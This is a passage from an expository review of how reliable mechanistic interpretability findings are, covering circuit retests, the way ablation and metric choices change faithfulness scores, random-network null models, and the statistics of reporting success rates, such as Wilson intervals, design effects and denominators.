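Researchers can also agree that certain neurons matter but disagree about what they compute, as happened with small networks trained on group composition. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form what mathematicians call a group, because doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to identify the combined result, ab. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test all of them.

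Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use matrix algebra:

1. The network converts a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement, ρ(ab).
3. It scores every possible answer c by tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the two matrices cancel out to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

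They had good evidence for this. In the network they studied most closely, two sets of such matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the output scores, and deleting the other 15% did no harm. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that matched the more important set ruined performance. They then checked seven groups and two network designs, with four training runs of each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. The matrices varied from run to run, so they warned that studying a single network is not enough.

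Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a neuron took only a few distinct values. For example, all rearrangements that move a particular card to a particular place might produce the same value. Such a set of rearrangements is called a coset. In 228 networks, more than 99% of the neurons showed at least some of this pattern.

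In the simplest version of their account, a neuron tests whether a particular card ends up in, say, place 5. The first rearrangement contributes a number that depends on where it puts the card. The second contributes a number that depends on which place it takes a card from to fill place 5. If these are the same place, the card ends up in place 5 and the two numbers cancel. Otherwise, they leave a positive or negative remainder. The neuron can output only positive values, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative remainders. Tests for all 25 combinations of card and place are enough to identify the result.

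Most of the evidence for matrix algebra also fits the coset account. A network that scores answers by counting the cosets they share with ab will produce scores that correlate with the traces Chughtai and colleagues calculated, even if it never multiplies matrices. The rest of the evidence was that the network stores the matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues could reproduce this only in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

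They also ran an experiment that favours their account. They changed the neurons to output the absolute value of the remainder. If the neurons detect cancellation, this should help, because one neuron can then do the work of two. Across 128 networks, accuracy was perfect and the remaining error fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then reported a structure that both groups had overlooked. The matrices do appear in the weights, but they only rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. For five cards, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors, which the matrices rearrange in the same way as the cards. This helps explain why one group saw matrices in the network and the other saw sets of rearrangements.

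Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee high accuracy with less work than trying every input. For the five-card networks, the program was three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, their own explanation may be incomplete, or the calculation may be too cautious.

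Wu and colleagues call their account a step towards unifying the two earlier ones. Lan and colleagues claim a little more, writing that this third paper showed both to be "partially correct". The dispute arose because most of the tests Chughtai and colleagues ran would have given the same result under either mechanism. Hand-picking was not the cause, since both sides had studied many networks, and running the same tests on more networks would not have helped.

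### Planning rhymes in other models

In the best-known case study by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" active before it began writing the line that ended in that word. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the model's weights, but they can look for the same mechanism in other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for it in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the original study.

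The paper's definition of planning has two requirements. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. A model needs backward planning if it writes "His hunger was like a starving" because the line is going to end with "rabbit", but not if it picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

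The largest Qwen model can plan one word ahead and choose the current word to fit it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it usually continues with "an" rather than "a", to fit "accountant". Suppressing the features related to "accountant" made "an" less likely.

For poems, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 opening lines on 43 topics, written by a larger Qwen model. This is a much better sample than a few hand-picked couplets, although they traced circuits only for lines that a model had successfully rhymed, and for at most 100 of these per model. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. In the typical circuit they found, the larger models write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, they attend to the end of the first line to get the sound that the last word needs.

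To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the required sound at the end of the first line and activated those for a different sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed, so Hanna and Ameisen checked whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines and had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new sound. The model was about equally likely to find the new rhyme from either version, so the altered words did not clearly help. A few couplets did show planning over a short phrase. In one, a feature for "night" became active before "in the night".

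The most striking part of the rabbit example, a whole line built towards its last word, was therefore largely absent from these models. This is evidence against treating the poem as typical of how language models write verse. It doesn't refute the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because planning increased with size in the Qwen models and a more capable model may do more of it. The follow-up could also have missed some planning, since its automatic rule for identifying rhyme features found only some of them.

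Two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama is not active at the line break. This is only one feature per model, and activity alone is weak evidence of planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a causally active planning site only if replacing the activity there substantially redirects the rhyme. There is also some evidence that Gemma meets this standard, because steering at the line break can change its rhyme.

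### From Dallas to fifty states

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tested the other well-known example from Lindsey and colleagues, in which the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, on all 50 US states in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Birardi and Paulo wrote a program that groups the features in an attribution graph by how they respond to a few related prompts. For each pair of states, they suppressed the features for one and amplified those for the other. The model switched to the second state's capital for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs. In the 49 swaps that aimed for Austin, the program's groups produced that answer 40 times, while randomly chosen features never did.

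The success rate varied considerably between subjects, which nobody could have predicted from the Dallas example. It was 78% for writers of books in which a character appears, 42% for founders of companies that make a product, and 19% for painters' first names.

These percentages mostly measure how well people can steer the model with the features, not how often the model reasons in two steps. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. Some combinations contained only features for the answer, and amplifying features for "Sacramento" could make a model say "Sacramento" even if it never uses an intermediate step about California. They gave the random features the same number of attempts, so the labels clearly do identify features with the right effect.

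### Which circuits get a second look

The retests support the claim that published circuits contain components that matter. None found a circuit's main parts irrelevant to the behaviour, and the one score that researchers measured again under nearly the original conditions did not shrink. The retests give less support to the explanations of how those parts work. Tests on new sentences showed that the proposed procedure for finding the indirect object was incomplete, and new experiments showed that the evidence for matrix algebra also fitted another mechanism. The retests give the least support to the assumption that a mechanism found in one model will appear in the same form in others.

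Unlike the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, none of these groups drew its cases at random from a defined set of published work, so the retests do not provide a success rate for circuit research. Researchers prefer to retest findings that are famous and easy to set up, which favours simple tasks and small or open models. Nainani and colleagues, for example, describe indirect object identification as one of the most studied tasks in the field. It is hard to tell which way this selection biases the results. Surprising failures are probably easier to publish than confirmations, which would make circuits look worse than they are, but weak circuits that nobody builds on may never be retested, which would make circuits look better.

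## How much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices

The retests in the previous section changed the prompts or the network, but a circuit study can also give different results when a second researcher keeps both and changes the analysis. Any such study requires choosing what replaces an ablated component, which score to use, how large the circuit may be and which prompts to run. A complete set of these choices is an analytic specification, and a paper often reports the results of only one.

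Choosing among analyses can work like selective publication inside a single study. Readers of a circuit paper see one of the analyses that the researchers could have run, much as readers of the stroke literature see only some of the experiments that laboratories ran. If the researchers tried several analyses and kept the best, the score is too high, as it is when they pick the best of twenty circuits. But testing on new prompts won't reveal this bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten defensible specifications give the same circuit faithfulness scores from 0.50 to 0.95, averaging 0.70. A group that reports 0.95 will get about 0.95 again on new prompts, because the score comes from the specification, not luck. A group that chose its specification in advance hasn't selected anything, but its readers still can't tell that most of the alternatives give lower scores.

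### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation test:

- the units of the circuit, such as attention heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate a whole component, one connection between two components, or a path from input to output
- the replacement value, which can be zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another prompt
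- whether to ablate at every word position or only at those the circuit does not use
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The last two choices determine what the test measures. Even with those and the units fixed, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways to test whether a circuit can do its task alone, although some require too much computation to be practical. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination.

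Miller and colleagues rescored the 26-head circuit for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads with average values at specific word positions and got a score of 87%. Replacing connections instead of heads gave much higher scores, while making replacements at every position gave lower ones. Using values from other prompts instead of averages also gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely, to above 100%, where it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the test that replaces connections at specific positions. This test best matches the circuit's original description, and its median score was well over 100%.

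A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. If the model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Dividing first also raised the real circuit's score substantially. It produced a few values in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably for sentences on which the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

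Some of these disagreements arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues give an example with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled into the weights. One connection carries only the positions of the characters in the input. Replacing its activity with activity from another prompt changes nothing, since positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the activity with zeros destroys the position information, which makes the connection essential. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when grading search methods that used activity from another prompt, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the correct answer, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Similarly, zero ablation of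 the indirect object circuit tests whether it includes whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, while mean ablation does not test this. Readers therefore need to know which ablation produced the 87% figure to interpret it.

### Resampling the prompts

These choices also affect which circuit a researcher finds. Many automated searches estimate the importance of each connection on each prompt, average the estimates, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact calculation is slow, so most searches use an approximation based on gradients, for which the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

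To test how this noise affects the finished circuit, they used bootstrap resampling. They drew prompts at random from the original set, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and ran the whole search again. They did this 100 times for each of three tasks in three language models. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The overlap was 79% when they generated new data sets instead, and 80% when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrap resampling is above 80%.

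Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect. In one task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. For a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 8.6%. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either.

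On the indirect-object task, the overlap between circuits from the same model was even lower, at 7%. However, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the prompts, so their differences are better evidence about the search than about the network. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a larger sample or a better approximation might remove some of the instability, and that counting all connections equally could hide a stable core.

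### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

The most extensive test of analysts' choices is *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint that varied seven choices at once on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would give the same account.

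All of the options came from published software. Some ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so the full grid left out some combinations of options and had 18,480 specifications. Runs using one of the seven search objectives (the quantity used to score connections) always crashed because of a software error, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met their threshold, and the other 8,279 did not.

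A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. It named the part of the network where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on its size. The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

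N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. If six of ten specifications pointed to early layers and four to late ones, the flip rate F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. With nine possible statements, the flip rate can be at most about 89%.

Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5 to 73.8%). The most common statement, which 41% of the specifications produced, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared just 4% of their connections. Requiring everyone to make the same choice on one point would not have helped much:

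| Choice | Options | Flip rate if all analysts choose the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Score used to evaluate the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 (6 worked) | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed for sampling prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

### Large and small circuits

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which lower the median overlap. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the network. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, and 18% of all pairs combined these two sizes.

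Circuit size also explains most of the conflict between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. It must have been the one describing a distributed circuit in the early layers, because no other statement about distributed circuits was common enough. These circuits account for 87% of the specifications that produced it. A random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touches all 156 attention heads and feed-forward layers, and in that case the program always produces the same statement. For the largest circuits, the words "early layers" may reflect the program's design more than anything GPT-2 small does.

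Mahale recognised that size distorts the pooled results and repeated the comparison between circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches evidently pick up something real about the network. But this average also hides a lot of variation:

| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
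|---|---|---|
| 10 to 200 | 34 to 58% | 64 to 73% |
| 500 to 2,000 | 43 to 57% | 0 to 14% |
| 5,000 and 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The discovered circuits were more consistent than random circuits only up to 200 connections. In the middle range of sizes, random circuits were more consistent, but only because they touch nearly everything. The 27% includes the largest circuits, whose statements never differed, but at each size up to 2,000 connections, at least a third of the pairs disagreed.

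Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can carry out the same computation, so Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same sentences right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable. This argument is weak for the smallest circuits, which make up a third of the total and were right only 51% of the time. If being right means preferring the correct name to the other one, they were practically guessing, and guesses agree half the time whatever the mechanism. The larger circuits were up to 95% accurate and still got different sentences wrong, which is better evidence that they differ.

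Researchers are unlikely to publish a circuit that does no better than guessing, so the 73.2% probably overstates how often two publishable accounts would conflict, though the study doesn't give a separate figure for circuits that work well. Mahale also discarded 78% of the specifications that used one score (sufficiency) but only 0.3% of those that used another (comprehensiveness), so a single score supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. Changing the size categories kept the flip rate between 70 and 77%, and removing size from the statements lowered it to 57%. But Mahale designed the whole translation from circuits into statements, and different wording could give a different rate. The study covers one task in one small model. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and has planned, but not yet run, a replication on a second model.

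### Dead salmon and random networks

Researchers can also check whether a method finds something real by applying it to a system where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon whose signals significantly predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

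*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. Its equivalent of the dead salmon is a copy of BERT with random weights, which has never learned anything about language. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found several nominally significant correlations between its activity and whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activity, also did better than guessing.

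Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as the paper acknowledges. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may not be due to chance. Even a random network passes on information about its input. Different words produce different activity in it, so a classifier can learn which patterns go with "wonderful" and which with "awful".

A null model can separate the two. This is a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. The researcher runs her whole method on B such networks and counts how many, k, score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is then:

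p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even that few can be enough to show significance at the 0.05 level. In a test with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks. Comparison with random networks can also support a claim. In the small model Pythia-160m, probes could estimate a place's location from the vectors that represent its name, before any layer had processed them. Passing these vectors through random layers made the estimates worse. The trained model's final layers gave significantly better estimates than the random layers did, so training had added something.

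Features, the building blocks of attribution graphs, need the same check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into such features, on Pythia models of many sizes and on randomized versions of the same models. In many settings, features from the random and trained networks scored similarly on how well automatic explanations described them and how accurately they reproduced the network's activity. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't guarantee that the features matter to the network's computation. Showing that features are easy to describe is therefore not enough to show that the network learned them. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, and they don't claim that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

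### Known circuits against random ones

A circuit can be compared with random parts of the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six known circuits this way. Two came from networks with a program built into their weights, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers.

Shi and colleagues first set three strict standards. A circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse, the rest of the network should retain no information about the task, and every connection in the circuit should be necessary. Both built-in circuits met all three standards. A circuit for continuing repeated text met the second and third, and one for completing Python documentation met only the third. The circuits for indirect objects and for later years, both from GPT-2 small, met none. Shi and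 colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the later-years circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They drew 100 random circuits, so a circuit had to beat 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. All four discovered circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the network's connections, and the two from GPT-2 small passed even against random circuits with 90% of the connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that the known circuits are "far from being random subnetworks". This fits Mahale's comparison at small sizes and is stronger evidence, because it tests published circuits and measures how well they work.

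### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- Estimation error, where the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or arises by chance because there were many candidates.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
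- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, such as when a researcher shows that she can read sentiment from a network's activity and concludes that the network uses it.

Multiple-comparison correction addresses one form of estimation error, in which one of many attempts succeeds by luck. Shi and colleagues used it this way when they tested a circuit's connections one by one. Null models also address much of the fourth problem. Neither method can distinguish between two explanations that both fit for good reasons.

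*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with two internal parts, A and B. Both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher sets one part to 0, the other still reproduces the network's output perfectly, so either could be called the circuit. Neither result is due to chance, so both would remain after a correction for multiple tests, and testing more prompts wouldn't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A and B are the same size.

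A different intervention does help. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1. The explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it must be incomplete. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that uses only A, leaving the one that uses both. This works because the network is small enough for the researcher to know where to intervene. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

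In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such ties are in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 different ways, all consistent with their activity. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one.

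These counts include explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the number of distinct algorithms is smaller. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, which could mean that large language models have fewer alternative explanations too. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why.

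Whether a tie between two circuits matters depends on what the explanation is for. Either part of the two-part network is enough to predict its output, but removing A will not switch the behaviour off if B is left in place. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small and their backups are a similar arrangement. A researcher who finds two circuits that work equally well should report both until further interventions distinguish between them.

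## What reporting prevalence would require

None of the tests described so far shows how often circuit analysis succeeds, and Anthropic's estimate of about one prompt in four is hard to use. A usable estimate needs a defined list of cases, a random sample from that list, a success criterion chosen in advance, a count of every excluded case, and an uncertainty interval.

Suppose a research group uses a file of 4,000 questions that people have asked a model as its sampling frame. The group writes down what a successful analysis must show, then draws 60 questions at random. Ten turn out to be too long for the method, so the group traces the other 50 and succeeds on 12. It can report a success rate of 24% for the questions it traced and 20% for all those it drew. If it had not counted the ten long questions, readers would know only the higher figure.

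### Intervals for small samples

With n cases and an observed success rate p̂, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval for 12 successes in 50 is about 14 to 37%. The group could rule out a success rate of one half, but it couldn't tell one in six from one in three.

The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when every case succeeds, because it gives 100% with no margin of error. If the true success rate is 74%, the probability of ten successes in ten random prompts is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Ten out of ten is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%, at the one-sided 95% level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row, and both limits assume that the prompts were drawn at random.

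These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. The 2,450 pairs in the state-capital test by Birardi and Paulo came from only 50 states, and the result depended heavily on the target. The model could hardly ever be steered to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. Statisticians allow for such clustering by dividing the number of cases by a design effect:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

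Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Each target state has 49 pairs, so m is 49. If ρ were 0.3 (an invented value), the 2,450 pairs would carry as much information as 159 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 72.8% success rate would grow from 1.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The three smaller subject areas had only 10 or 12 entities each, so their success rates are much less certain than they would be with 90 or 132 independent pairs.

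### Prompts, effects and models

A percentage in a circuit paper can refer to prompts, the size of an effect, or models. The 24% in the example is a share of prompts, while the 87% for the indirect object circuit is a share of an effect, averaged over sentences. The completeness score of an attribution graph is also a share of an effect. For the Dallas prompt, the graph that Birardi and Paulo grouped automatically has a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a version annotated by hand. Both scores measure how much of one graph the labelled groups cover, not how many other prompts would produce a readable graph.

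The share of models usually comes from the smallest sample. A group that traces 12 of 50 prompts in one model, and accounts for 80% of the effect in each of the 12, still has a sample of one model. By the same calculation as for ten out of ten, one success out of one is consistent with any share of models above 5%, even if the group picked the model at random. Most groups instead pick a model because it is small, open or their own.

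### 926 failures on four benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to give the fullest accounting of this kind so far, in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They asked whether interpretability methods can explain language models' mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (multi-step tasks with simulated apps), MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (programming). They ran all of EvalPlus and random samples of the other three, so the failures come from a defined sampling frame.

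Each failure went through several steps:

1. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token in the answer, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed.
2. The researchers looked for a better token at the same position. It had to put the answer back on track when they substituted it.
3. They kept the pair only if the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than the better one's, which means odds of at least 2.7 to 1 in favour of the mistake.
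4. They divided this difference among the words of the prompt with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of an output score backwards through the network. The result is a heat map of the words that pushed towards or against the mistake. This is input attribution.
5. If the heat map didn't explain the mistake, they built an attribution graph. Its nodes are the model's entire internal state at one word and one layer, whereas Anthropic's graphs use features from an approximate copy.

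In one IFEval failure, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The heat map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against writing a comma, although it did in a larger model. In a failure on MATH, the model wrote a 0 after "1.4" when continuing the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰, which begins 1.41. Explaining this error might require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, and these graphs are too coarse for that.

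Most failures never reached the heat map:

| Benchmark | Failures | Usable token pairs | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 55 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 51 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 37 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 53 | 19.6% |
| Total | 926 | 196 | 21.2% |

The numbers of usable pairs follow from the published percentages. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two-thirds of failures were excluded because no alternative token would have corrected the answer. On EvalPlus, 43.3% of failures were excluded because the researchers could not identify a first wrong token.

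### The share explained under different denominators

Tan and colleagues sorted the usable cases into those that the heat map explained, those that only the graph explained, and those that neither explained. The heat map explained most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, a substantial share remained unexplained even with the graph.

EvalPlus is the benchmark for which the published counts fit together best. Two raters classified 19 cases, discussed how to apply the categories, and classified another 34, which makes 53. They counted 12 of the first batch and 24 of the second as explained by one method or the other. The success rate then depends on the denominator:

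| Denominator for EvalPlus | Cases | Share explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable token pairs | 53 | 68% | 55 to 79% |
| Failures with an identifiable wrong token | about 153 | 24% | 18 to 31% |
| All failures | 270 | 13% | 10 to 18% |

Across all four benchmarks, the methods can't have explained more than 21% of the failures, because only 21% had a usable pair. On their project page, Tan and colleagues write that the method reveals meaningful patterns "in the majority of cases". This is true of the usable pairs but not of all the failures. In the abstract, they refer more cautiously to "some failure cases".

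The right denominator depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether the method will help with a new bug should use 13%. Someone who wants to know how often these models fail because they neglect a relevant word can't treat the excluded cases as evidence either way. That share would be 13% if none of the 217 excluded EvalPlus failures had a cause the method could have recognised, and 94% if all of them did. The excluded cases probably differ from the rest, because a mistake that depends on one token is simpler than one that builds up over many steps. Tan and colleagues leave such accumulated errors to future work.

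They could also have excluded fewer cases. In 12 failures, they tried three other plausible tokens in place of the better one, and on average 7.5 of the ten most influential words stayed the same. This suggests a looser rule would have made more cases usable without changing the heat maps much, although 12 is a small sample.

### The 57 cases in the appendix

An appendix to the same paper analyses 57 cases and describes them as all the clean ones: 21 from IFEval, 19 from EvalPlus and 17 from MATH. The percentages in the main text imply 145 clean cases for these three benchmarks. Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 19 EvalPlus cases match the raters' first batch, before the discussion, and the first batches for IFEval and MATH contained 21 and 16 cases. The 57 are therefore probably an earlier part of the data plus one more MATH case.

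The heat map explained 34 of the 57 cases, or 60% (47 to 71%). If these cases are typical of the 145, it explained about 14% of the 626 failures on the three benchmarks. The graphs' contribution is less clear. In the raters' first batches, one method or the other explained 35 of 56 cases, hardly more than the heat map alone explained in the appendix, but the raters assigned those labels before the discussion and may have changed them afterward.

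The published percentages for exclusion reasons also don't quite match the share of failures that were usable. For IFEval, the reasons account for 86.5% of the failures, which would leave 13.5% usable instead of 20.8%. For MATH, they would leave 35.6% instead of 40.7%. Two of the IFEval percentages, 17.3% and 67.3%, can't come from 265 failures, because no whole number of cases gives them. They match 9 and 35 out of 52, so this breakdown may describe a smaller sample.

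None of this changes the main finding. Readers can spot the discrepancies only because Tan and colleagues published far more of their numbers than most circuit researchers do. Reports of clinical trials usually include a flow diagram showing how many patients were lost at each step from recruitment to analysis. The same diagram for prompts would have made it easy to see where the 57 cases fit.

### Judging whether an explanation succeeds

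The heat map counted as an explanation if a rater could clearly see the reason for the failure in it. Before their discussion, the two raters agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of the 34 new EvalPlus cases (73 to 95%). The four cases they still disputed could move the share explained by 12 percentage points, which is almost as much as the sampling error.

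Raw agreement also looks better than it is when one category is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters judge at random but each call 70% of cases explained, they will agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

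A mechanical criterion avoids disputes between raters but may be an easier test to pass. Tan and colleagues took 60 failures at random and masked the words of the prompt one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked in all 60 cases, after an average of 1.7 words. The same kind of heat map succeeds about 60% of the time when judged by eye. A cruder method based on gradients passed the masking test in 97% of cases but needed an average of 3.7 words. Masking shows that the highlighted words affect the answer, but a person may still not understand why the model went wrong. Masking randomly chosen words would have shown how easy the test is to pass.

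A group that chooses its criterion after seeing the results can report whichever of these rates it prefers. It could instead fix one criterion beforehand, have people who did not build the graphs apply it, and report the other rates as well.

### The lack of a natural list of behaviours

Prompts can be sampled from a benchmark or from a log of what people ask a model, but there is no such list of behaviours, and their number depends on how someone divides them up. Suppose a method succeeds on questions about capital cities and fails on nine other behaviours, a success rate of one in ten. If the capitals of states, provinces and countries count as separate behaviours, the rate becomes three in twelve, although the model and the method have not changed.

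Sampling prompts and reporting the results by type is easier. Success rates can differ widely between types. In the raters' first batches, Tan and colleagues had an explanation for 18 of 21 IFEval cases but only 5 of 16 MATH cases. At these rates, a collection with nine instruction-following failures for every mathematical one would have a success rate of about 80%, and the reverse mixture about 37%. An overall success rate is therefore meaningful only if the mixture is stated.

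A log of ordinary use contains a real mixture of requests, but few examples of the rare behaviours that may matter most, such as help with a dangerous request. Researchers can deliberately sample more of these examples so that they have enough to report a separate rate for the rare behaviour. They can then give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate.

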